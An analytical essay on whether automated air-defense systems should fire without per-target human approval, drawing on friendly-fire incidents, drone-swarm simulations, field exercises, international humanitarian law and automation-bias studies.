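No outcome of the investigation appears to be public. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses.

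If the reports are right, a person had three chances to catch the error and missed them all. A fire-control system that refused to launch at any aircraft giving a friendly IFF reply might have saved the F-15Es if their transponders were on and the Kuwaiti jet could read them, but neither condition has been publicly confirmed. A fully automatic interceptor following the controller's mistaken directions would have attacked the same aircraft. The pilot apparently spent his time on three jets, so the shots had little to do with how many drones one person had to judge.

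### A drone, two F-16s and an airliner

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, part of the EU mission in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. German officials said afterwards that the crew couldn't identify the drone and had asked allies in the area whether it was theirs, but nobody claimed it. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

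In this case there was only one target and no sign of overload. People made the check that per-target approval is supposed to provide, but it failed because the answer was wrong or went to the wrong people. The drone survived because of a breakdown. More automation on the frigate would have changed little, but a data link showing the drone's own position would have identified it.

Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, on August 26, 2024, while he was helping to repel a raid of more than 200 missiles and drones. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, said that a Ukrainian Patriot battery had shot him down because units were poorly coordinated. Zelensky dismissed the commander of the Air Force four days after the crash, without giving that as the reason. No published finding appears to have established whether the cause was friendly fire, pilot error or debris from a target.

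Of these cases, this one comes closest to a mass attack in which defenders may have hit their own side. A fighter chasing a cruise missile flies in the same direction at a similar speed, sometimes a short distance behind. A battery can identify the missile correctly and still endanger the jet by firing. To prevent that, a person or machine would need to know where the fighter was, or keep it out of the battery's zone, as the coalition did with Israeli and American jets in April 2024. Studying the target more carefully would not be enough. The problem will grow as Ukraine sends more fighters and interceptor drones after the jet-powered Gerans.

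On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged its controls. The pilots got it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian air defense missiles had exploded a few meters from the plane.

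Russia can close airports to make identification easier, but this plane was already on its way in. Its crew had reported losing satellite navigation. Jamming meant for drones can also stop an airliner from broadcasting a reliable position, and so remove one clue that it is an airliner.

Russia hasn't disclosed who approved the shots or what the missile crew saw. A machine with access to civil flight data could have recognized the plane as a scheduled flight near its destination. If it had only a radar track and an order to fire at anything low near the city, it would have had no basis for holding fire. Either a crew or a machine should have treated the airliner's large radar echo as a warning. An earlier order to turn back all civilian flights would have protected the plane whether a person or a machine controlled the missiles.

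The latest loss came on December 4, 2026, when a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that another American aircraft wrongly targeted it, according to Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly, though an official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it. The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Nobody has said yet what the other crew saw, or whether software proposed the target.

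### Would a machine have held its fire?

Advocates of automation can point out that people were involved in every friendly-fire shot whose circumstances are known, and didn't prevent it. Gettysburg had a captain, a full watch team and an admiral's staff, and it still fired twice. People forget to pass on a fault at a change of watch when they are tired, and see what they expect when they are frightened. A machine can carry out every available check on 200 tracks in the time a person needs for one. In the model above, it could achieve the three-check error rate even with ten seconds per track. If human approval doesn't prevent such mistakes, it lets more drones and missiles through for little benefit.

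This is a good argument for letting machines check identities, but a weaker one for letting them fire. The machine's three checks help only if they work, and on Gettysburg the important ones had failed together. A machine that no longer receives IFF replies may misidentify every returning jet in the same way within seconds.

The argument for keeping people involved is that they have information the machine never receives. Hodges knew that the plan had changed. The strike group's lawyer saw that something was wrong, and the aircrew could say so on the radio. This didn't save the first jet, but it could have saved the second, because there was time between the shots for someone to order a stop. An automatic system would have to be connected to all of those people and allowed to act on what they said.

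The list of accidents is also biased against people, because a shootdown leaves wreckage and an investigation, while a correct decision to hold fire leaves at most a log entry. In April 2024, F-15E crews over Jordan recognized cars by their headlights and ruled them out as targets, and British and American ships let friendly jets pass for months. A fair comparison with automatic systems would have to count these decisions, along with the friendly aircraft that those systems left alone.

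Public evidence suggests that these errors result more from bad information than from too many targets. In the two best-documented naval cases, Gettysburg and Hessen, there were few or no attackers. Mass attacks can still make such errors more likely, because they bring more friendly aircraft into the same airspace, disrupt flight plans and leave less time to notice a broken system. Human approval helps most when the approver has information that the machine lacks, such as a camera feed or a direct line to the carrier's flight controllers. If an officer only confirms the label on the screen, the approval step adds delay and very little protection.

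The public accounts of the investigation don't explain why Gettysburg didn't fire on the third aircraft it targeted that night. A sailor may have recognized it as a returning jet, in which case human approval saved its crew. Or the cruiser may have held fire only because a radio call from the pilots already under attack finally got through.

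## What would automated engagement take over from people?

Western programs automate up to four jobs: sorting and ranking tracks, matching weapons to targets, aiming, and deciding to fire. Only automating the last removes human approval, but automating the others affects what the person approving sees and how long they have to judge it. Whether automation helps depends on the job. Software that blocked firing at a known friendly track could have saved the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down, but software that fired by itself would probably have hit it anyway.

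### Sorting and ranking tracks

If a radar, a camera and a microphone each detect the same 50 drones, an operator could face 150 marks on a screen. Sensor fusion software works out which marks belong to the same drone and shows one track per drone. US Army engineers built such software for Project Flytrap, a series of American and allied counter-drone exercises in Europe. DefenseScoop's *Army maturing counter-drone command and control architecture at Project Flytrap exercise* reports that the engineers wanted to avoid overloading soldiers with information. The tracks appeared in an Android app the soldiers already used, and soldiers could direct weapons from a distance.

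The Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401) in August 2025 to coordinate its defenses against drones. According to Unmanned Airspace, the task force has chosen Anduril's Lattice, which connects sensors and weapons, as its common command software in an $87 million order. The task force's July 2026 handbook limits artificial intelligence to sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, and leaves people to decide what to engage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. The task force expects to allow machines more freedom in combat than in the United States.

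Sorting can still determine which drones a crew shoots at. If the software shows an officer only ten of 50 tracks, nobody will approve a shot at the other 40. The crew may also fire once and miss the second drone if the software merges two drones into one track, or waste an interceptor if it splits one drone into two tracks.

Software can also rank the tracks by danger. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a program trained to do this by reinforcement learning, which means it tried many choices in a simulation and gradually favored those that scored well. In the simulation, fifty drones attack an area with three protected zones, and the program picks a target for each of four weapons. It loses points when a drone hits a zone, and loses more if the warhead is bigger or the zone is more valuable.

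When a trained program chose the weapons' targets in 500 simulated attacks, the drones did an average of 40.7% of the damage they could have done if none had been stopped. The figure was 52.1% with a hand-written rule based on warhead size, distance and the value of the zones. The weapons were locked on a target 67% of the time under the program and 53% under the rule. Each weapon needs two seconds to turn halfway round, so part of the gain may come from choosing targets that require less turning. The remaining damage suggests that four weapons were too few, however well the software ranked the targets.

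Palmas intends the program to advise operators, who would approve or change its ranking, but the experiment included no operators. The simulated attack would have given them little time, because the drones start about 125 meters from the center of the nearest zone. Flying straight at top speed, the fastest would cover that distance in about four seconds and the slowest in about 13. The officer in the invented battery, who takes 20 seconds per target, would not have had time to approve a single shot. People could still decide beforehand how much each zone is worth.

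### Choosing a weapon for each target

Weapon-target assignment looks easy, but picking the best available shot first can give a poor result. Suppose three interceptors have these chances of stopping three drones:

| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| Interceptor B | 85% | 30% | 20% |
| Interceptor C | 60% | 50% | 40% |

A crew that always takes the best remaining shot sends A to drone 1, then C to drone 2, which leaves drone 3 for B. On average this stops 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 drones. If the crew compares complete plans, it sends A to drone 2, B to drone 1 and C to drone 3, which stops an average of 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.4 = 2.1. The chance of stopping all three rises from 9% to 29%. Moving A to drone 2 lowers its chance of a hit by only five percentage points and frees drone 1 for B, whose chance rises by 65 points.

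If some drones threaten more important places than others, the software multiplies each chance by the value of what it protects:

value of a plan = sum of (value protected × chance of a hit)

Three interceptors can be assigned to three drones, one each, in only six ways, which a person could compare on paper. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best assignment without trying them all. Its workload grows at most roughly with the cube of the number of matched pairs, so doubling both sides takes up to about eight times the work, which a computer can still do very quickly.

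The method assumes one interceptor per drone. If two interceptors attack the same drone and each has a 60% chance of destroying it, the second adds only 24 percentage points to the overall chance, because the first has often destroyed the drone already. Finding the best plan is much harder when more than one interceptor can attack the same drone, and software often produces a good plan rather than the best one.

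The US Army's 1970s command post could already assign missile units automatically. In October 2025 the Army chose Anduril after a competition for new counter-drone fire control. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) gives no results. Anduril officials said in a company statement, reported by Janes, that Lattice would manage automated fire control and speed up the steps from detection to defeat. Managing fire control could mean anything from proposing a weapon to firing it.

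If a person still approves the shots, approving targets rather than specific pairings of weapon and target lets the software reassign weapons without new approval. Suppose an officer recognizes drone 2 in the example as friendly. The best plan then sends A to drone 1 and C to drone 3 and keeps B in reserve. The software would need new approval to send A if the officer had approved "B against drone 1", but not if the officer had approved drone 1 as a target for any weapon.

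### Six interceptors against ten drones

The simulations in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* repeat this assignment throughout an attack. Six interceptors defend a zone against ten drones and can fly at least three and a half times as fast as the drones. The software ranks the attackers, pairs them with interceptors by the Hungarian method, and revises the pairs as detections appear and vanish. It limits how often an interceptor changes targets because each change wastes some of the interceptor's flight.

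The interceptors stopped 99.9% of the attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6% over another 5,000 with uncertain sensing. At those rates, an average of 1.4 drones would get through in each ten-drone attack with uncertain sensing, compared with one drone in every hundred such attacks with perfect sensing.

Most of this gap probably comes from sensing. The two sets of runs also used different models of the links among the attackers, but swapping those models in a smaller test made little difference. The results suggest that once software matches weapons to targets well, a defender may gain more from better sensors than from faster decisions.

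The smaller test ran each version of the software 100 times with slightly faster interceptors. None of the ten attackers got through in 23% of runs with the full software, and in 7% when it took the best available pairing first. Removing a module that predicted the attackers' movements left the result at 23% and cut computing time by 85%. Requiring more confidence before the software counted a drone as detected gave 27%, which isn't clearly different from 23% with so few runs. So the test doesn't show that every loss of sensing quality lets more drones through.

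The simulation has no airliners or friendly drones, so poor sensing can let attacking drones or missiles through but can't cause a shot at the wrong aircraft. In a real attack, poor sensing could cause both errors.

### Aiming

At Flytrap, soldiers tried the SMASH 2000L, a rifle sight that locks on to a drone and fires at it automatically, according to Task & Purpose. The soldier still points the rifle and so chooses what the sight can lock on to, but the sight makes it much easier to hit a small moving target.

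Bullfrog, from the Texas company Allen Control Systems, is a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun. The company says Bullfrog shot down all seven drones within range in a US Army test at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Allen Control Systems’ Bullfrog defeats drone swarm during US Army test*. Seven drones are too few to establish a hit rate. A gun that shot down two drones out of three on average would get seven out of seven about 6% of the time. The company's account also omits how many drones stayed out of range and how close together the seven arrived.

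The only figure Allen Control Systems gives about operators is that more than 40 soldiers qualified on the system in under 30 minutes. This suggests that the controls are simple, but it doesn't show whether those soldiers could tell a hostile drone from a friendly one during a raid.

Bullfrog, which the company calls autonomous, finds targets by itself but leaves the final decision to fire to the operator, according to The Loadout Room, a military website. The Army is paying $1.5 million to fit it to combat vehicles for tests (Roaten, *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*). In July 2026 the company announced that the Marine Corps had chosen it for a light counter-drone vehicle, and that the Army and Navy were already using it (Soldier Systems Daily, *Fort Indiantown Gap Expands UAS, Counter-UAS Training*, 2026).

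As with automated interceptor drones, faster aiming can make human approval the slowest step. For example, a gun might stop a drone in three seconds, while its gunner takes five seconds to approve each one.

### Deciding to fire

The Phalanx gun on many warships can already find a target, track it and fire without an order once the crew has switched it to automatic. The crew still decides when to switch it on, chooses its settings, and can stop it. Casey wants a similar arrangement for the machine guns on Army vehicles.

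C-UAS Hub's *Anduril selected for U.S. Army’s Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* argues that swarms can strike before people finish deciding, and that operators face more targets than they can track or defeat. Only the first claim supports firing automatically, and the article gives no times to back it up.

Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs JIATF 401, told West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in June 2026 that the greatest challenge was "authorities and approvals" rather than technology. He was mainly talking about permission to use the equipment at all, such as aviation regulators' approval to fire lasers in American airspace. One of the task force's first steps was to tell base commanders clearly what they were allowed to do about a drone. A machine that fired by itself would need the same permissions, so his remark is not an argument for automatic fire.

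### What the field tests measured

In June 2024, eight companies brought nine counter-drone systems to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to 50 drones at a time converged on one target from different heights and directions. They included jets, propeller drones and small helicopters, and weighed from under 20 pounds to over 1,000. The companies didn't know the details of the attacks beforehand.

Colonel Michael Parent, who oversaw acquisitions for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said no single weapon could have beaten the attack. He also said the systems had to avoid engaging the same drone more than once. Without coordination, if four weapons each picked one of ten drones at random, at least two would pick the same drone about half the time. Parent thought the systems were better than those in earlier demonstrations. But Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* (2024) reports that officials declined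 to discuss how well the systems had performed, and *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* (Lacdan, 2024) gives no performance data.

JIATF 401 ran its own test, Operation Clear Horizon, within 30 days of its creation. Special forces soldiers who had recently worked in Ukraine and eastern Poland flew drones against equipment from every US military service. Some drones used radio or mobile phone networks, while others trailed a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Ross said the test showed a need for common command software and for weapons that physically stop small drones. He didn't mention slow approval among its lessons.

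Flytrap also exposed problems that arise before anyone has to approve a shot. *V Corps leaders share lessons learned on counter-UAS training from Project Flytrap* (Collins, 2025) reports that in 2025 the radio-frequency detectors could not find fiber-optic drones, so soldiers had to rely on microphones or cameras. *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5* (Edwards, 2026) reports that networks also struggled to process data from many sensors in real time.

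The exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026 came closer to testing the people. About 150 American soldiers fought a company of British paratroopers, with tens of drones in the air at a time. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck, the American squadron commander, said the crowded air picture "could quickly become overwhelming", even with a plan for controlling the airspace. This was partly because his soldiers had to keep their own drones flying while they looked for the enemy's. The picture became clearer as they adjusted the software, which is some evidence that better sorting can reduce a crew's workload without taking over its decisions.

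Kruck also wanted to know how equipment that works for an hour in a demonstration would perform after 36 hours with tired, stressed soldiers. When reporters asked how many drones his unit had shot down, he had no figures yet (Wright 2026, in *FlyTrap 5.0*). The day after that press conference, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress there were "not good solutions" anywhere in the world for swarms attacking an Apache helicopter, according to Army Times.

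This was the first exercise to use JIATF 401's common test standards. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) describes how evaluators paired instrument readings with feedback from operators on more than 20 systems. If the instruments recorded when each track appeared and when a soldier approved a shot, the Army may already have the decision times missing from public studies. No public account of these tests gives approval times, the number of friendly drones engaged by mistake, or how often operators rejected the software's advice.

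### Limits on automatic fire

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a system to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. JIATF 401's handbook adds rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability as constraints on autonomy. Engineers have to turn these principles into settings that a machine can check, and each setting can be too strict or too loose.

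| Limit | It could allow a wrong shot if | It could let a drone through if |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A friendly aircraft strays inside | The radar places the drone outside |
| Time | A friendly flight returns late | The attack comes early |
| Target type | A friendly drone looks like a hostile one | The attacker changes the drone's appearance |
| Speed | A helicopter flies as fast as a propeller drone | The attacker switches to jets |
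| Height | The radar puts a helicopter too low | The drone flies above the ceiling |
| Stop command | The supervisor notices a mistake too late | The supervisor stops a correct shot |

An area limit controls which targets a gun may engage, but not where its bullets land. Bullfrog can use the M240 machine gun, whose bullets can travel more than three kilometers. A gun that engages drones only within one kilometer could still hit someone well outside that range, unless engineers also restrict the directions it can fire in.

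How well a limit on target type works depends on how accurately the sensors classify drones. Palmas assumed that sensors classify a drone's size correctly 80% of the time and misclassify a small drone as large 10% of the time. With such sensors, a machine set to fire only at large drones would fail to fire at one large drone in five and would fire at one small drone in ten.

Height is hard to measure at long range. A one-degree error in the radar's upward angle changes the measured height of a target ten kilometers away by about 175 meters. The software also has to define whether a ceiling of 1,000 meters is above sea level or above the ground, which makes a large difference in hilly country.

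Combining limits prevents some wrong shots, because a friendly aircraft has to fall within every limit before the machine fires at it. But each limit also excludes some real attackers. If five limits each wrongly exclude 5% of hostile drones, and the errors are independent, the machine is allowed to fire at only about 77% of them. A commander who loosens the limits to include the rest also raises the risk of firing at friendly aircraft.

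The stop command works only if the supervisor is fast enough. Suppose a gun starts on a new target every three seconds, and the supervisor needs seven seconds to notice a mistake and press the button. By then the gun has started on two more targets, and nobody can call back the bullets already fired. A longer pause between targets would give the supervisor more time but would also slow the defense.

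Engineers also have to decide whether the gun should keep firing when it loses contact with the supervisor. They face the same dilemma with an interceptor drone that loses its radio link. Because a gun stays in one place, a cable from the console could prevent jamming, but a short cable would keep the supervisor close to the place under attack.

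## Can people keep control without approving every target?

Limits on an automatic gun matter only if the defense needs the gun to fire without an order. Skeptics doubt that it does. Some think operators have enough time, or that commanders could add operators. Others think shortages of things other than operators and their time matter more, or that one human decision can cover many targets.

### Most raids last for hours

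A raid of 500 drones over eight hours averages about one drone a minute for a whole country. Some raids are slower. NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) covers a raid that began at 6 p.m. on October 31. More than 40 drones were still in the air when the Air Force issued its morning report. If that report covered 15 hours, Russia sent a drone every two minutes on average. As with the larger raid in May, one officer could in principle have judged them all. A drone that crosses several sectors may need a new decision in each, but usually from a different crew.

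According to the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, Russia sometimes spreads its drones out in small groups to overload the defenses, and F-16s fly hundreds of kilometers to shoot down a few Shaheds, one at a time (Руденко, 2026, *F-16 змушені долати сотні кілометрів заради кількох "Шахедів"*). The tactic mainly uses up aircraft and flying hours. At 900 km/h, a 300-kilometer flight takes 20 minutes, so a 20-second decision to fire adds very little time.

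But an average doesn't show the busiest two minutes. If 30 of the 64 jets in that raid had reached one city within two minutes, someone there would have had to decide every four seconds. Fast weapons are also becoming more common. Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones in August, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. On the night of October 24 to 25, it launched only 153 drones and missiles, but nearly 100 of them were jet drones or Banderol cruise missiles, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with nearly 100 jet-powered drones and Banderol missiles* (2026).

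The skeptics are probably right about a long stream of slow drones. Against a tight salvo of jets they need another argument.

### More people could approve the shots

Lieutenant General Gainey, the US Army's missile defense commander, ranked extra sensors, intelligence and people above autonomy. The Ukrainian interceptor commander Varshava wants more piloted crews before more automation. In the example of 30 jets, five officers sharing the work evenly could judge them all in two minutes.

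Dividing the sky among five officers might not keep people in control. If 18 of the attacking jets come through one sector, the officer there needs six minutes to judge them, while the others have little to do. Software can avoid this by giving the next track to whichever officer is free. But officers then judge tracks in parts of the sky they haven't been watching, and may not know that a friendly jet has just flown in.

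Staffing is the larger problem. Filling one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four officers at 40 hours each, or about five with leave and training. Five seats in each of 50 places would take 1,250 trained officers, most of whom would have little to do on most nights. They would also get tired. Fatigue may be why assignment slowed from night to night in the US Army's 1975 test.

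Commanders could keep fewer officers on duty by calling in extra ones only after an early warning, which propeller drones usually allow. They could also keep a pool of approvers in one national center and connect them to whichever city is under attack. A national pool would bring back a weakness of Ukraine's system in early 2022, when crews waited for calls over jammed radio links. Extra officers also don't help when a missile leaves time for only one decision.

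### Other shortages come first

General Jarrard of US Northern Command complained about sensors and weapons, and RUSI found that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it made them. The Gulf states and the United States also used up many of their interceptors in 2026. If these are the real limits, most defenders don't yet need to automate approval.

Advocates of automation can answer that cheap interceptors may soon end the interceptor shortage, leaving human approval as the limit on interceptions. Ukraine says it could build more than 2,000 interceptor drones a day. Its developers want each one to reliably destroy one Shahed, according to Kyiv Post.

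But better interceptors would also reduce the number of decisions. Suppose an officer must approve every launch and 30% of launches succeed, roughly the rate one Ukrainian program had when it began combat use. Each kill would then take an average of 3.3 launches, or 67 seconds of decisions at 20 seconds each. With an interceptor that almost never missed, it would take about 20 seconds. The officer could save the same time with unreliable interceptors by approving each target once and allowing launches to continue until it is destroyed.

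The advocates predict that human approval will limit how many targets a defense can intercept. This may become true for some defenses within a few years, so armies have good reason to start measuring approval times. The prediction isn't evidence that approval is the limit today.

### One decision can cover many targets

Legal writers mostly make a different argument, which is that defenders don't have to choose between approving each target and approving none.

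The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepts that one human decision can lead to several strikes. But its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets a strict test. Before switching on a weapon that selects its own targets, a commander must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC counts defensive fire as an attack and treats each engagement as a separate attack. So if a gun fires at 40 drones after someone switches it on, the commander must have judged 40 attacks beforehand.

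A commander can do this only if few outcomes are possible. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wants states to keep such weapons away from civilians and supervised by someone who can intervene. An incoming missile suits these limits better than a truck because a missile is always a military target, while a truck's status depends on how people are using it.

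Some defenses already work this way. The ICRC (2016) describes weapons against missiles and rockets that have a single task, mostly target objects, operate in a limited area for a limited time, and have a procedure for switching them off. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a uniform rule for all autonomous weapons. They think milder human control might be enough for certain defensive systems, but not for a weapon that looks for targets among civilians.

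Campaign groups tend to ask for more. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British group Article 36 with making "meaningful human control" over individual attacks central to the debate. That demand doesn't specify whether a person can judge an attack beforehand or must do so as it happens. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) is a study of air defense systems published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Bode and Watts treat what the operator can do when using the weapon as most important, so they don't consider careful limits set the day before to be enough.

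At a UN conference in Geneva in November, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During it, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control.

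An officer who authorizes a machine to fire at whatever enters an area in the next ten minutes has chosen supervised automatic engagement, not group approval, even if the area is small.

Group approval can save a lot of time. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 20 tracks needs 400 seconds. Suppose software finds that the evidence on 17 of them is consistent and marks the other three as doubtful. If the officer spends 30 seconds on the 17 together and 20 seconds on each doubtful one, the work takes 90 seconds. But the officer saves that time by not looking closely at the 17, and so could miss a friendly jet that a closer look might have revealed.

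### When approval is only a formality

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a person who approves a shot has some control over it. An officer who has three seconds to decide, and only a red symbol on a screen to judge by, may have very little control.

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, argues that human control is sometimes impossible, or an illusion that distracts from other ways to make weapons safe. One of its examples is a ship's self-defense system, which may work worse with a person in the loop. Bode and Watts examined 28 air defense systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They also think human control over air defenses has often become meaningless, but they want international law to stop that trend. If they are right about the operators,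 per-target approval may already be weaker than its defenders think, and group approval could be weaker still.

The main worry is automation bias. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification and to a practice of relying on its automatic settings.

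Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew most.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft by its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

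In the easier rounds, where all the features needed for a correct answer were visible, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, from the study's statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but the study didn't test that.

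Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The 516 trials counted for the cadets almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Rejecting correct advice can still be disastrous. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

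People rely on a machine much more when they have little to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, labeled as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and participants had to recall what the label was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

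These participants could look at the image for as long as they liked, while the cadets had only seconds. The tasks and people differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that independent evidence may matter more than extra time. For example, an officer who sees a camera picture for five seconds may catch more mistakes than one who looks at a symbol for a minute.

The rates give a rough idea of how many mistakes approval would stop. Suppose software labels two friendly aircraft as hostile. An officer who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would approve an average of 0.17 wrong shots, stopping about 92% of the mistakes. An officer who gave way as often as Holbrook's participants did would approve an average of about 1.2, stopping about 42%.

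Real operators could do better or worse than this. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice. An air defense officer usually sees the machine's label first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, but the evidence for it was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. People may not notice when they defer to a machine, though, so their behavior is better evidence than their own accounts.

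More accurate software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully.

### Fewer choices and less responsibility

Armies keep people in the decision partly so that someone is responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested how overseers' sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices.

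Their 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos in which a simulated delivery drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left six, four, two or one of the actions available and grayed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine rounds it always left the correct action available. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

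Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups. They also felt they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome, but they decided faster and more accurately. Felt responsibility, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

An officer whose console recommends "engage" and offers a button to refuse is in a similar position to the group with one action. Those participants rejected the action in only about 3% of rounds. The recommendation was right in nine rounds out of ten and rejecting it never saved the drone, so even participants who were thinking carefully had little reason to reject it. Refusal is more useful in air defense, where holding fire can save a friendly crew.

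The participants were not trained overseers, and their choices had no real consequences. The study also measured how responsible they felt, but a commander may be fully accountable under the laws of war without feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-choices", which leave a person to take the blame for an outcome they had no real way to change. Adding a second button to a console doesn't give an officer a real choice if the officer has no information that would justify pressing it.

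### When group approval is a real decision

Bode and Watts set three requirements for meaningful control: operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices. Operators also need a way to abort. For group approval in air defense, these requirements can translate into four conditions that a crew could check before and during a raid.

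**Reliable identification.** The officer needs evidence beyond the machine's label for each track in the group, and a quick way to remove any track that is in doubt. Larger groups need more reliable labels. The table shows the chance that a group contains no friendly or civilian aircraft, assuming that labeling errors are independent.

| Targets in the group | 99% of hostile labels correct | 99.9% correct |
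|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 67% | 96% |

If each target's identification is 99% reliable, an officer who approves 40 targets at once has a one-in-three chance of including at least one aircraft that nobody should shoot at. Splitting the 40 into eight groups of five reduces the total risk only if the officer checks the targets more closely.

The officer has to know which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby, and whether the systems that show them are working. On USS Gettysburg, the new watch didn't know that IFF had failed. Software could automatically withdraw a group approval if IFF or the data link stops working, so the crew has to reassess the remaining tracks.

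**Limited time and area.** An approval should end before the situation has changed enough to make it unsafe. One simple limit is:

longest approval = distance to the nearest friendly aircraft outside the area ÷ its speed

If that aircraft is 40 kilometers from the edge of the area and flies at 800 km/h, it could enter in three minutes. The officer would have to renew the approval before then or make sure the pilot stays out. A fighter already inside the area needs its own protected zone.

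**A stop command that works in time.** The ICRC (2019) lists what a supervisor needs in order to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or physical control. In numbers:

time to notice + time to react + signal delay < time until nobody can stop the weapon

How much control a supervisor keeps after launch depends largely on the weapon. If an interceptor drone flies for two minutes, the supervisor can spend most of that time watching its camera feed and can call it off, as long as the radio link holds. If the weapon is a missile that the crew can't recall, a stop command protects only the targets that haven't been fired at yet.

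Crews could test whether officers' approval is a real check by adding simulated friendly aircraft, falsely labeled as hostile, to a raid in an exercise. If officers approve intercepting most of them, the approval is a formality.

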